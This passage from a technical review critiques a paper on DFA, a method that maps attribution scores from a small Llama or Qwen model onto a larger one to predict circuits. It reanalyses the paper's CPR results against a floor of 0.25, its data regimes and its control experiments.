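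A component that only relays information hardly needs its own gate during training, because it gets most of the clean signal from the component before it, so the sparsity penalty pushes its mask value down. This could cause trouble when the circuit is tested later. If the test gives excluded components the values they have in an untouched corrupted run, a relay excluded for its low mask value will block the signal.

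### The training objective

The loss that training minimises has two parts:

loss = KL(clean output ‖ blended output) + λ × average mask value

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible next token, the clean probability is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the clean probability to the blended one, and the divergence is the sum of these products. If the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, "John" 0.1 and everything else 0.1, while the blended run gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.24. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

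If the loss included only the divergence, it could be minimized by setting every mask value close to 1. The blended run would then reproduce the clean one almost exactly, and the "circuit" would be the whole model. To discourage this, the loss also includes the average mask value, multiplied by a weight λ. In the toy case, the average is (0.92 + 0.23 + 0.38) / 3, or about 0.51. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the total loss would be about 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29.

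The constant λ sets the penalty for keeping components intact. In a target model with 700 components, keeping one fully intact instead of fully corrupted adds λ/700 to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the divergence by more than that. At λ = 0 the best circuit is the whole model, and at a very high λ it is nearly empty. But the penalty doesn't push mask values towards 0 or 1, because two components at 0.5 are penalized as much as one at 1 and one at 0. Training can therefore end with many mask values in between.

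The paper doesn't specify the value of λ, the optimiser or the number of passes over the training data, so anyone who wants to repeat the work has to rely on the code that Shao and colleagues link to.

### What "no target circuit" means

DFA needs no labels from the target model because it evaluates W only against that model's own clean output. As an alternative, Shao and colleagues try running attribution on the target model for a set of training tasks and fitting W to those scores.

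Training does, however, run the target model constantly. Each update needs its clean output, a blended forward pass, and a backward pass through the whole model to find how the loss depends on each mask value. By the chain rule, the divergence changes with one component's mask value at this rate:

(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the divergence

This is the attribution patching formula again, with the divergence replacing the logit difference and the blended run replacing the clean one. Every backward pass in DFA therefore produces an attribution-like score for every component of the target model. Shao and colleagues say that DFA learns a target circuit without direct attribution on the target model. That's true for a task W has never seen, since predicting its scores takes only attribution on the source model and one matrix multiplication. On the training tasks, DFA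 avoids the separate attribution run but does much the same computation many times. It can save compute only if W is then used on enough new tasks.

### Ranking the components

After training, Shao and colleagues discard the mask. They rank the target components by predicted score and compute a CPR, as they would with scores from direct attribution. In the toy case the order is 1, 3, 2, so a one-component circuit contains component 1, and a two-component circuit contains components 1 and 3. Doubling all the source scores would make the mask more extreme but leave the ranking unchanged.

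The test differs from the training in two ways. First, training uses partly open gates, whereas the test either keeps a component or corrupts it, so a mask that relies on many half-open gates may make a poor circuit once each gate must be fully open or closed. Second, the training divergence, like CMD, is lowest when the circuit matches the full model, while CPR can improve beyond that point. Dropping a head that lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can therefore improve CPR, even though DFA's training favors keeping it. If anything, this mismatch should put DFA at a disadvantage against direct attribution, which ranks harmful components last.

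### What the matrix can learn from a few tasks

W has hundreds of thousands of weights, but the experiments use only six tasks. Shao and colleagues write that they train W on many source score vectors, but they don't say how many distinct vectors each task has. Scoring different batches of prompts would give several vectors for one task, but these would probably be similar.

Training on a source vector s changes each row of W in proportion to the corresponding source component's score. In the toy case, source component 1 scores eight times as high as source component 2, so its weights change eight times as much. A source component that scores zero on every training task keeps its initial weights.

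With plain gradient descent, one can write down what the trained matrix predicts for a new task:

predicted scores = s_new × W₀ + sum over training vectors of (s_new · s_t) × g_t

W₀ is the matrix before training, and s_t is one of the source vectors used in training. The vector g_t has one number for each target component and collects all the changes that training made on account of s_t. The dot product s_new · s_t multiplies the two source vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it's large when the same source components matter for both tasks. (Optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, follow this formula only roughly.)

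Suppose training on a task with source scores (0.8, 0.1) raises one target component's predicted score by 1. That component's predicted score then rises by about 0.89 for a new task with source scores (0.7, 0.2), but by only 0.26 for one with scores (0.1, 0.9).

The prediction for a new task is a mixture of the target patterns that W learned for the training tasks, weighted by how much the new task resembles each of them in the source model. This is sensible when tasks share components, such as name-copying heads. But if the large model has a head that only the new task needs, W was not trained to raise that head's score, and the sparsity penalty may well have lowered it.

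The dot products can also be large for unrelated tasks. If a few source components score high on every task, every new task will resemble every training task, and W will predict roughly the same target components each time. The predicted circuit could then be fairly faithful without using much information about the new task.

### Three ways to divide training from testing

Shao and colleagues train and test W in three regimes, which differ in how close the training tasks are to the test task.

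- Same task (they call it in-distribution): W trains on one task and faces new examples of it.
- Related task (near-distribution): W trains on addition and faces subtraction, or the reverse. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge form the other pair. Indirect object identification and MCQA have no partner.
- Held-out task (far transfer, or zero-shot): W trains on every task except the one it will face.

The same-task regime provides the least evidence about transfer. If a task has a single source vector s, W only has to produce one list of target scores. It can produce any list, because one source component with a non-zero score can set every target score through its row of W. A vector of random numbers would work as well as s, provided it stayed the same in training and testing. With a single source vector, DFA therefore amounts to learning a mask directly on the target model. The regime is still a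 useful check that the training works, and Shao and colleagues describe it as a measure of whether the alignment has enough capacity.

Only the held-out regime matches the practical promise of DFA, which is that someone could study a new behaviour in the small model and read off a circuit for the large one. The amount of training data also varies a lot between the regimes:

| Test task | Training examples, same task | Training examples, related task | Training examples, held-out task |
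|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | none | 55,280 |
| MCQA | 110 | none | 65,170 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 17,400 | 30,880 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 34,400 | 47,880 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 1,119 | 63,029 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 2,251 | 64,161 |

Shao and colleagues caution that the regimes have different data budgets. For MCQA, the held-out regime has almost 600 times as many examples as the same-task regime, so a better held-out score could come from more data rather than from a more general map.

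The held-out test is also less strict than it sounds, because five of the six tasks have a close relative in the training set. When addition is the test task, subtraction supplies 17,400 of the 30,880 training examples. When one half of ARC is the test task, the other half is in the training set. MCQA isn't paired with another task, but it shares its answer format and type of corrupted prompt with both halves of ARC. Indirect object identification is the exception, so it's the hardest test of whether W has learned something general. When it is held out, addition and subtraction make up 94% of the training examples.

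### Distributed Alignment Search

Shao and colleagues compare DFA to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues that also learns a correspondence and tests it by intervening on activations. Unlike DFA, DAS aligns a neural network to a causal model that a researcher wrote by hand.

In two-digit addition, for example, a researcher might guess that the network computes whether the units digits produce a carry, and write a small causal model with "carry" as one of its variables. DAS then searches for the part of the network's activations that plays the role of this variable. To test a candidate, one copies that part from a run on 21 + 13, which has no carry, into a run on 27 + 15, which has one. If the candidate holds the carry, the network should output 32 instead of 42.

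DFA replaces the hand-written model with a second neural network, so researchers don't have to guess the algorithm first. This helps with behaviours that no one understands yet, but the result explains less. A successful DAS run links part of a network to a named variable. DFA identifies a head in the 3B model as probably important for subtraction, but the researcher still has to find out what the head does.

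A large weight from a source head to a target head is weak evidence that the two do the same job. Training uses only a handful of distinct source vectors, so many different matrices would make the same predictions on the training tasks, and they could link the target head to quite different source heads.

Other methods compare two networks without a hand-written model, but they don't use importance scores. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) transfers neural activity between networks in both directions and uses the resulting behaviour to measure how similarly they work. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues) trains sparse features that span the layers of two vision models, with losses that reward sparsity and fidelity to the models' outputs. Both methods use the contents of the activations. DFA discards those contents for the source model and keeps one number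 per component, which makes the map simple but means it is based on very little information.

### Limits that come from the design

DFA transfers importance scores for whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks. If an MLP block does several jobs and only one matters for the task, DFA can only keep or corrupt the entire block. This is a serious restriction for MLP blocks, since they make up just 28 of the 3B Llama model's 700 components.

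Because the scores don't include connections between components, two tasks that use the same source heads in a different order can give W nearly the same input, and W then has to predict nearly the same target circuit for both. The target model's connections do play a role during training, because each component computes its activation from the blended outputs of the components before it. But they only affect which components get a high score, and DFA's output doesn't include any edges.

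A linear map with no offset can't represent some simple relationships either. For example, a target head might matter only when two source heads are both important. Its predicted score should then be negative when only one source head is important and positive when both are. But a linear map adds the two separate effects, so two negative scores sum to a more negative one. The sigmoid doesn't help, because it preserves the order of the scores. Shao and colleagues also try a nonlinear map, which can represent such cases but can overfit the training tasks more easily.

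Each matrix works for only one pair of models. Its rows and columns correspond to particular components, so the 1B-to-3B matrix can't project scores from 1B to 8B. Even a 3B model retrained from a different random seed would probably need a new matrix, because the heads that perform a given function can be in different places between training runs.

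## How much of the larger model's circuit does the projection recover?

Shao and colleagues get their best result on Llama-3 1B to 3B. On held-out tasks, the circuits that DFA predicts for the 3B model have an average CPR of 0.44, against 0.38 for circuits from direct attribution on the 3B model itself. On the other five pairs, direct attribution wins by a wide margin. These are the averages with NAP-IG-Inputs, the attribution method behind their main results:

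| Source and target | DFA, same task | DFA, related task | DFA, held-out task | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

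The related-task averages cover only arithmetic and the two halves of ARC, so they aren't comparable with the other columns. On those four tasks alone, the held-out average for the first pair is 0.46, slightly above the related-task average. The Qwen rows leave out addition.

CPR doesn't check whether DFA and direct attribution pick the same components, so two quite different circuits can have the same score.

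### Why a useless circuit scores 0.25

In MIB, a ranking gets a CPR of 0.25 even if its circuit recovers nothing until it includes every component. CPR is the area under a curve that joins the measured points with straight lines, and the two largest circuit sizes are 50% and 100% of the components. Faithfulness for this ranking is 0 at every size up to 50% and 1 at 100%, so the area is a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 1.

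Shao and colleagues follow MIB's definition of CPR but don't list the circuit sizes they use. However, an untrained random matrix scores exactly 0.25 on all six tasks for their main pair, which fits this calculation.

If the smaller sizes also follow MIB (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 20%), the score breaks down like this:

CPR ≈ 0.25 + 0.4 × f(50%) + 0.2 × f(20%) + a small remainder

Here f(50%) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps the top half of the components. The remainder comes from the circuits with 10% of the components or fewer, and adds only about 0.15 even if all of them are perfectly faithful. CPR therefore depends mostly on the faithfulness of circuits that contain between a fifth and a half of the model.

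An average of 0.44 is 0.19 above the floor. A circuit would get this score if it recovered nothing with a fifth of the components (140 in the 3B Llama model) and about 48% of the performance with half of them (350). Other curves give the same score, such as one with 20% recovery at a fifth of the components and 38% at half. None of these curves looks much like the small, nearly complete circuits that researchers usually hope to find.

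Scores can fall below the floor, because a circuit can do worse than the fully corrupted model, which makes f negative. For instance, on ARC-Easy with the 1B-to-8B pair, DFA scores 0.17 after training on ARC-Challenge. The floor can also be somewhat higher than 0.25, because a random ranking sometimes keeps enough of the right components to recover a little.

### What remains above the floor

Shao and colleagues summarise DFA's performance with the recovery ratio, which is its CPR divided by that of direct attribution. They don't subtract the floor from either CPR. On MCQA, they report ratios of 103% for Llama 1B to 3B, 50% for 1B to 8B, 45% for 3B to 8B, and between 28% and 33% for the three Qwen pairs.

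This makes weak results look better than they are. Direct attribution scores 1.13 on MCQA in Qwen 3B, so a circuit that recovers nothing, and therefore scores 0.25, would still have a recovery ratio of 22%. On the indirect-object task with the NAP-IG-Activations scores, DFA and direct attribution both score 0.25 on Qwen 0.5B to 3B, so the reported recovery is 100.2% even though both circuits are useless.

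A fairer measure is the share of direct attribution's gain over the floor that DFA also achieves:

share = (DFA − 0.25) / (direct attribution − 0.25)

Shao and colleagues don't report this share. Calculated from their rounded averages, it changes the picture considerably:

| Source and target | Held-out average divided by direct average | Share after subtracting the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 116% | 146% |
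| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 63% | 44% |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 35% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 33% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 36% | 10% |

Without the correction, DFA seems to recover about a third of what direct attribution finds in Qwen, but with it the share falls to a tenth or less. The 146% for the first pair is also less impressive than it looks, because direct attribution is only 0.13 above the floor for that pair.

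### Where DFA beats direct attribution

The results by task show where the advantage on the first pair comes from. Each cell gives the held-out score for DFA and then the score for direct attribution, again with NAP-IG-Inputs:

| Task | Llama 1B to 3B | Llama 1B to 8B | Llama 3B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| MCQA | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 1.02 | 0.46 / 1.02 |
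| Addition | 0.51 / 0.26 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Subtraction | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.46 / 0.37 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.97 | 0.27 / 0.97 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.94 | 0.25 / 0.94 |

In the 3B model, DFA's overall lead over direct attribution, the reference method, comes entirely from the three tasks on which direct attribution fails almost completely (the indirect-object task, addition and subtraction). On these tasks, DFA averages 0.44 and direct attribution averages 0.26. On MCQA and the two halves of ARC, where direct attribution works at least moderately well, DFA again averages 0.44 and direct attribution averages 0.49.

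Arithmetic also raises the result for the 8B model. Without addition and subtraction, DFA's share of the gain over the floor for 1B to 8B falls from 44% to 27%. Shao and colleagues plot the faithfulness curves for subtraction to show how closely DFA follows direct attribution. Direct attribution scores lowest on this task in both target models, so its score there is the easiest one to match.

A ranking based on the target model's own gradients can do no better than a random one. A likely reason is that circuits made of whole components are fragile. Suppose a task needs five components and fails if any one is missing. A random half of the model would contain all five only about 3% of the time, and an otherwise good ranking would also fail if it put one of the five near the bottom.

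Gradient methods can make that kind of mistake. Edin and colleagues prove that gradients share a weakness of one-at-a-time patching: when a head attends mainly to positions that hold the same value, the gradient for each attention score nearly vanishes. Components that determine where the head attends can then look unimportant. Normalisation causes a similar problem. When researchers remove one component's output, the residual stream vector often gets shorter, and the next normalisation step scales up everything that remains, which hides part of the effect of the removal.

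DFA does well on arithmetic. With the NAP-IG-Activations scores, it reaches 0.82 on addition in the 3B model when addition is the held-out task, its highest score on any Llama or Qwen pair. A circuit would score 0.82 if it recovered everything with half of the components and 85% with a fifth. A good circuit for addition therefore exists in the 3B model at the level of heads and MLP blocks. All three versions of direct attribution missed it, scoring 0.25 or 0.26. DFA found it without training on addition, although it did train on subtraction, which makes up more than half of the training examples in this case.

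The score of 0.67 on addition for 1B to 8B is also a real gain, since direct attribution does reasonably well there, at 0.46. So the results show only that DFA can sometimes find better circuits than these three gradient methods, mostly for arithmetic.

### Do small models give cleaner signals?

Shao and colleagues explain DFA's wins by the cleaner signal that attribution, in their view, gives in smaller models.

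*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found integrated gradients noisy in deep models, which independently supports part of this explanation. But if the explanation is right, direct attribution should find good circuits in the small source models, and it doesn't find them in the small Llama model.

Shao and colleagues also ran DFA in reverse, from the 3B Llama model to the 1B, and that experiment required direct attribution on the 1B model:

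| Task | DFA from 3B to 1B, held-out task | Direct attribution on 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| MCQA | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Addition | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Subtraction | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Direct attribution averages 0.31 on the 1B model, below its 0.38 on the 3B and 0.73 on the 8B. On addition and subtraction, it's at the floor. The 1B model's importance scores for addition therefore don't give a faithful circuit even in the 1B model. Yet when DFA projects the 1B model's scores into the 3B model, the resulting circuit scores 0.51. (Shao and colleagues label the attribution method in this table with its edge-level name, but they use the two names interchangeably elsewhere, so these are probably node scores like the rest.)

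DFA also beats direct attribution in the reverse experiment, by 0.44 to 0.31. The source there is the larger model, so the advantage can't come from a cleaner signal in a smaller source, which is another problem for their explanation.

For Qwen, by contrast, direct attribution works well on the 1.5B model, averaging 0.82, so the source scores should be good. But DFA from the 1.5B model reaches only 0.31 on the 3B model. The source models with the most faithful circuits are not the ones that transfer best, although there are only a few pairs to compare and differences in CPR between models are hard to interpret.

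I think a simpler explanation is that DFA is trained on the results of interventions on the target model. These interventions measure how the output changes when many components change together, whereas attribution estimates each component's effect from gradients. This advantage is the same whether the source model is larger or smaller. The source scores may then only need to differ enough between tasks for the matrix to distinguish the tasks.

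Shao and colleagues also conclude from the reverse experiment that transfer from large to small is often easier, and compare this to compression being easier than extrapolation. The held-out averages don't show that, since DFA scores 0.44 in both directions. Transfer from large to small does score higher in the same-task regime (0.46 against 0.38) and the related-task regime (0.48 against 0.45). They tested only this one pair in reverse.

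### A weak reference

Stronger direct attribution would be a harder test. Edin and colleagues modify the gradients to account for components that compensate for each other, and report the best results so far on MIB's circuit track. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, Jafari and colleagues' variant of attribution patching, does better on the same benchmark than the other attribution methods they tried. RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients in their main experiments need ten.

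Arora and colleagues also show how much is lost by working with whole components. In Llama-3.1 8B, they found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on a subject-verb agreement task. Shao and colleagues use different tasks, and a neuron is a much smaller unit than an MLP block. But a circuit that needs half of the model's heads and MLP blocks to recover half of the performance is a very rough description by comparison.

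Neither of these stronger methods appears in the DFA experiments, so we don't know whether DFA would still score best on arithmetic. We also can't say how close DFA comes to the best possible circuit, because the highest achievable CPR is unknown. For that reason, Mueller and colleagues include in MIB a model they trained to contain a known circuit. Shao and colleagues don't test DFA on such a model, where they could count how many of the correct components it finds.

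### The other two attribution methods

With plain attribution patching (NAP) and NAP-IG-Activations, DFA looks better relative to direct attribution, mainly because direct attribution gets worse. Each score below is an average over tasks, with DFA in the held-out regime. The shares are again calculated from the rounded averages:

| Source and target | NAP: DFA / direct | Share above floor | NAP-IG-Activations: DFA / direct | Share above floor |
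|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.37 / 0.30 | over 100% | 0.46 / 0.33 | over 100% |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.32 / 0.40 | 47% | 0.37 / 0.47 | 55% |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.30 / 0.40 | 33% | 0.43 / 0.47 | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.31 / 0.49 | 25% | 0.36 / 0.51 | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.30 / 0.66 | 12% | 0.33 / 0.68 | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.31 / 0.66 | 15% | 0.30 / 0.68 | 12% |

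The 82% for Llama 3B to 8B is the best result outside the first pair, but few researchers would choose this comparison, because someone who wants a circuit in the 8B model can run NAP-IG-Inputs on it directly and get 0.73. DFA's best held-out average for that model, across all sources and attribution methods, is 0.46. For Qwen 3B, the best averages are 0.87 for direct attribution and 0.33 for DFA.

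The ranking of the pairs also depends on the attribution method. With NAP-IG-Inputs and plain NAP, the 1B model is a better source for the 8B model than the 3B model is, but with NAP-IG-Activations the 3B model is better.

Some of this variation may be chance. The tables list one value for each setting, with no range over repeated training runs, and values can differ a lot between similar settings. With NAP-IG-Inputs, DFA scores 0.67 on held-out addition in the 8B model when the source is the 1B model, but 0.27 when the source is the 3B model. With NAP-IG-Activations on the 1B-to-3B pair, it scores 0.82 on addition but 0.28 on subtraction, although the two tasks are closely related.

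On MCQA with Qwen 1.5B to 3B and NAP-IG-Activations, the untrained random matrix scores 0.39, while DFA scores at most 0.30. This contradicts Shao and colleagues' claim that DFA outperforms simple baselines in all cases. It also suggests that a difference of 0.1 on a single task means little, because it can arise by chance.

This matters for the scores they describe as DFA's "best", which are the highest from the three regimes for each task. If the scores vary by chance, the highest of three will tend to be too high. It may also come from a regime in which the matrix was trained on the test task itself.

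The choice can change which method wins. With NAP-IG-Activations on Llama 3B to 8B, DFA's held-out average is 0.43, below the 0.47 for direct attribution. Taking the best regime for each task raises DFA's average to 0.54, so it appears to be ahead. The reported 181% for subtraction on the same pair with NAP-IG-Inputs also comes from taking the best regime. It uses the related-task score of 0.67, while the held-out score of 0.46 would give about 124%. The held-out scores are the right ones for judging transfer to a new task.

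### Is a wider gap harder to cross?

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap between the source and target models grows. They suggest that larger models may spread their computation over more components, which would make that computation harder to predict from a small model's scores.

The Llama results don't show this clearly. DFA's held-out averages with NAP-IG-Inputs are 0.44 for 1B to 3B, 0.46 for 1B to 8B and 0.38 for 3B to 8B, so the pair with the widest gap in model size has the highest score. The recovery ratio is lower for the two pairs that target the 8B model because direct attribution scores 0.73 on that model and 0.38 on the 3B. Since CPR has no common scale across models, we can't tell whether DFA got worse, direct attribution got better, or the 8B model allows higher scores.

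The difference between families is much clearer. Qwen 0.5B and 1.5B have nearly the same number of components, 360 and 364, yet DFA captures only 7% of direct attribution's gain over the floor. Grouped-query attention can't explain this, since both families use it. Venkatesh's finding that important heads move to layer 0 between the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models doesn't explain it either, because the 1.5B-to-3B pair does almost as badly.

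Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution scores may be noisier in Qwen models or that their components may be organised differently. Noise seems unlikely to be the main cause, at least with NAP-IG-Inputs, because direct attribution has its highest averages on the Qwen models.

The same-task regime should be the easiest, since the matrix can in principle produce any ranking there, but DFA scores only 0.29 to 0.31 on the Qwen pairs, against 0.82 to 0.87 for direct attribution. If DFA's training can't find a good circuit in Qwen even for the task it trains on, its low held-out scores are weak evidence about whether small and large Qwen models share mechanisms.

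Something similar happens on the best pair. For addition in the 3B Llama model, training on 34,400 addition problems gives a CPR of 0.29, training on subtraction alone gives 0.43, and training on all five other tasks gives 0.51. The amount of data doesn't explain this, because the held-out regime has slightly fewer examples than the same-task regime. Worse results after training on the test task probably indicate a problem with the training, such as the mismatch between the half-open gates in training and the all-or-nothing test. Shao and colleagues instead take the strong held-out scores as a sign that the matrix learns something general, which is also possible.

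Two variants of DFA on this pair help to narrow this down. In one, Shao and colleagues replace the matrix with a two-layer neural network and keep the training objective. In the other, they keep the matrix but train it to reproduce the direct attribution scores of the target model. These are the average CPRs:

| Version | Same task | Related task | Held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA with a matrix | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
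| DFA with a two-layer network | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Matrix trained to match direct attribution | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The two-layer network reaches 0.53 on addition in the same-task regime, compared with 0.29 for the matrix, so the same objective can produce better circuits than the matrix did. Shao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and generalisation, since the network does worse on held-out tasks. But the network also has constant offsets, which the matrix lacks, and these alone might account for some of the improvement. A comparison with a matrix that has offsets would have helped to test this.

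Shao and colleagues take the third version's weak results as evidence that learning from interventions works better than learning from attribution scores. That's probably right for this pair of models, but the comparison was unfair because the scores the matrix was trained to reproduce were nearly useless on the indirect-object, addition and subtraction tasks. A fairer test would use the 8B model, where direct attribution works well.

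### GPT-2 and tasks that a model can't do

Shao and colleagues also tried DFA on the older GPT-2 family. The indirect-object task is the important one here because GPT-2 Small can do it but fails at the other five tasks, and the larger GPT-2 models probably aren't much better at those five.

| Source and target | DFA, same task | DFA, held-out task | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small to Medium | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
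| GPT-2 Small to Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 Medium to Large | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

The held-out scores are exactly at the floor on all three pairs. The same-task scores are barely better, even though the matrix trained on 10,000 indirect-object examples in that regime. The held-out scores could be low because the matrix had trained only on tasks that GPT-2 can't do, but that doesn't explain the same-task scores. Direct attribution finds circuits that beat the full model. DFA isn't trained to do that, but a good match to the full model would still score close to 1, and DFA scores far below that.

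The scores on the other tasks look more striking but are less informative. For addition on GPT-2 Small to Medium, DFA scores −1.09 in the same-task regime, −0.76 in the related-task regime and −0.09 in the held-out regime. On GPT-2 Small to Large, it scores 0.60 on held-out addition, which would be one of its best results in any family.

These extremes are possible because faithfulness divides by the difference between the full model's score and the fully corrupted model's score. When a model can't add, changing the numbers in the prompt hardly affects its preference for the right answer, so the difference is close to zero. Suppose the full model scores 0.6, the corrupted model 0.5 and the circuit 0.3. Faithfulness is then (0.3 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = −2. If the full model could do the task and scored 4.5, with the other two scores unchanged, faithfulness would be −0.05.

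Averages over tasks have the same problem. DFA's same-task average on GPT-2 Small to Medium is 0.10, well below what a random ranking would get, because of the addition score alone. Without that score, the average would be 0.34, which is no more informative because the model can't do four of the five remaining tasks either.

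## Does the small model's information do the work?

When transferring from Llama-3 1B to 3B, DFA predicts fairly faithful circuits even for held-out tasks. Two explanations could produce the same CPR. The small model's scores might indicate which target components matter for the new task. Or training might find a set of target components that works for most tasks, in which case W would predict a similar circuit from almost any input.

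Researchers who use probes have the same problem. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a way to check whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. The same probe is trained on a control task, in which each word type gets a random label. A linear probe that tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy reached 71.2% on the control task, so the 97.2% alone is weak evidence about the representation. For DFA, the equivalent check is to remove the small model's information and measure how much of the CPR remains.

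### A matrix that can produce any mask

Suppose we want W to turn one source vector s into a list of target scores z. These weights do it:

weight from source component i to target component j = s_i × z_j / (s · s)

Here s · s is the sum of the squared source scores, which is 0.65 for s = (0.8, 0.1). To get the target scores z = (2, −1, 0), the first row of W should be (2.46, −1.23, 0) and the second (0.31, −0.15, 0). The first target score is then 0.8 × 2.46 + 0.1 × 0.31 ≈ 2.0. This works for any z and any s that isn't all zeros.

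A single W can also give each of several tasks its own arbitrary list of scores, as long as no task's source vector is a weighted sum of the others. With the 1B Llama model as the source, this is possible for up to 528 tasks, and Shao and colleagues use six. W could therefore store six unrelated masks even if the two models had nothing in common, so only held-out tasks can test transfer.

Other learned maps have scored well even when the explanation they seemed to support was wrong. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Their nonlinear maps matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the indirect-object task with 100% accuracy under intervention, even though untrained models can't do the task.

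A linear map isn't safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, used Distributed Alignment Search with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It joined a direction that separates inputs by some property to an unrelated direction that changes the output. In Pythia 1B, the map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1 8B, it seemed to find the "carry" variable in two-digit addition, but removing the two dimensions it used only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. (Models can sometimes compensate for a removed part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't need those dimensions.)

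Something similar can happen in model stitching, where a trained layer connects the first part of one network to the last part of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes cases where this layer uses cues that neither network had learned to use.

DFA's held-out test is stricter than the tests these maps passed, because W must predict a circuit for a task it wasn't trained on. But the test still doesn't show what the prediction is based on.

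### What determines the prediction for a new task

Shao and colleagues don't analyse how W generalises. Under plain gradient descent, W's prediction for a new task is its initial projection, s_new × W₀, plus a weighted sum of the target patterns learned in training. Each pattern's weight is the dot product of the new source vector with a training vector. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, give this formula for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, and note that the mathematics dates from the 1960s. The formula has three consequences for DFA.

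Very little of the source information reaches the prediction. If each of the five training tasks has a single source vector, the new task's 528 scores affect the learned part of the prediction only through their dot products with those five vectors. If all five dot products are zero, the prediction comes only from the initial projection, an untrained matrix that predicts useless circuits.

Second, components with high scores on every task can hide the differences between tasks. Suppose two training tasks have source vectors (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), and the new task has (5, 0.9, 0.1). Apart from the first component, the new task is much more like the first training task. But its dot products with the two training vectors are 25.9 and 25.1, so W blends the two patterns almost equally. Without the first component, the dot products would be 0.9 and 0.1.

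Third, a W trained on a single source vector learns only one pattern. If the initial weights are small and the dot product is positive, the dot product only scales that pattern, so every new task gets the same ranking of components, whatever its source scores are.

Adam follows the formula only roughly. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that for least-squares problems, plain gradient methods that start from zero reach only solutions that are weighted sums of the training inputs. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) points out that the usual versions of Adam and similar adaptive optimisers can reach solutions outside that set. But the third consequence still holds for Adam. When the source vector never changes, Adam's rescaling cancels the size of each source score and keeps only its sign, so W learns just one target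 pattern.

The number of distinct source vectors also matters, but it is not reported. If the vectors within a task were nearly parallel, the formula would give almost the same result as with one vector per task. If they varied a lot, W could learn more patterns and the source scores could have more influence.

### The four controls

Shao and colleagues test whether DFA depends on a real correspondence between the models by breaking one part of the method at a time:

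- Untrained matrix: W keeps its random initial weights.
- Scrambled source scores: W trains normally, but the source scores are in random order at test time.
- Permuted columns: W trains normally, but its columns are in random order at test time, so each predicted score goes to the wrong target component.
- Relative-depth map: instead of training W, they link each source layer to the two target layers closest to it in relative depth.

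These are the CPRs for Llama-3 1B to 3B with NAP-IG-Inputs, with the averages for the controls calculated from the rounded scores:

| Version | IOI | MCQA | Addition | Subtraction | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained matrix | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scrambled source scores | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
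| Permuted columns | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Relative-depth map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
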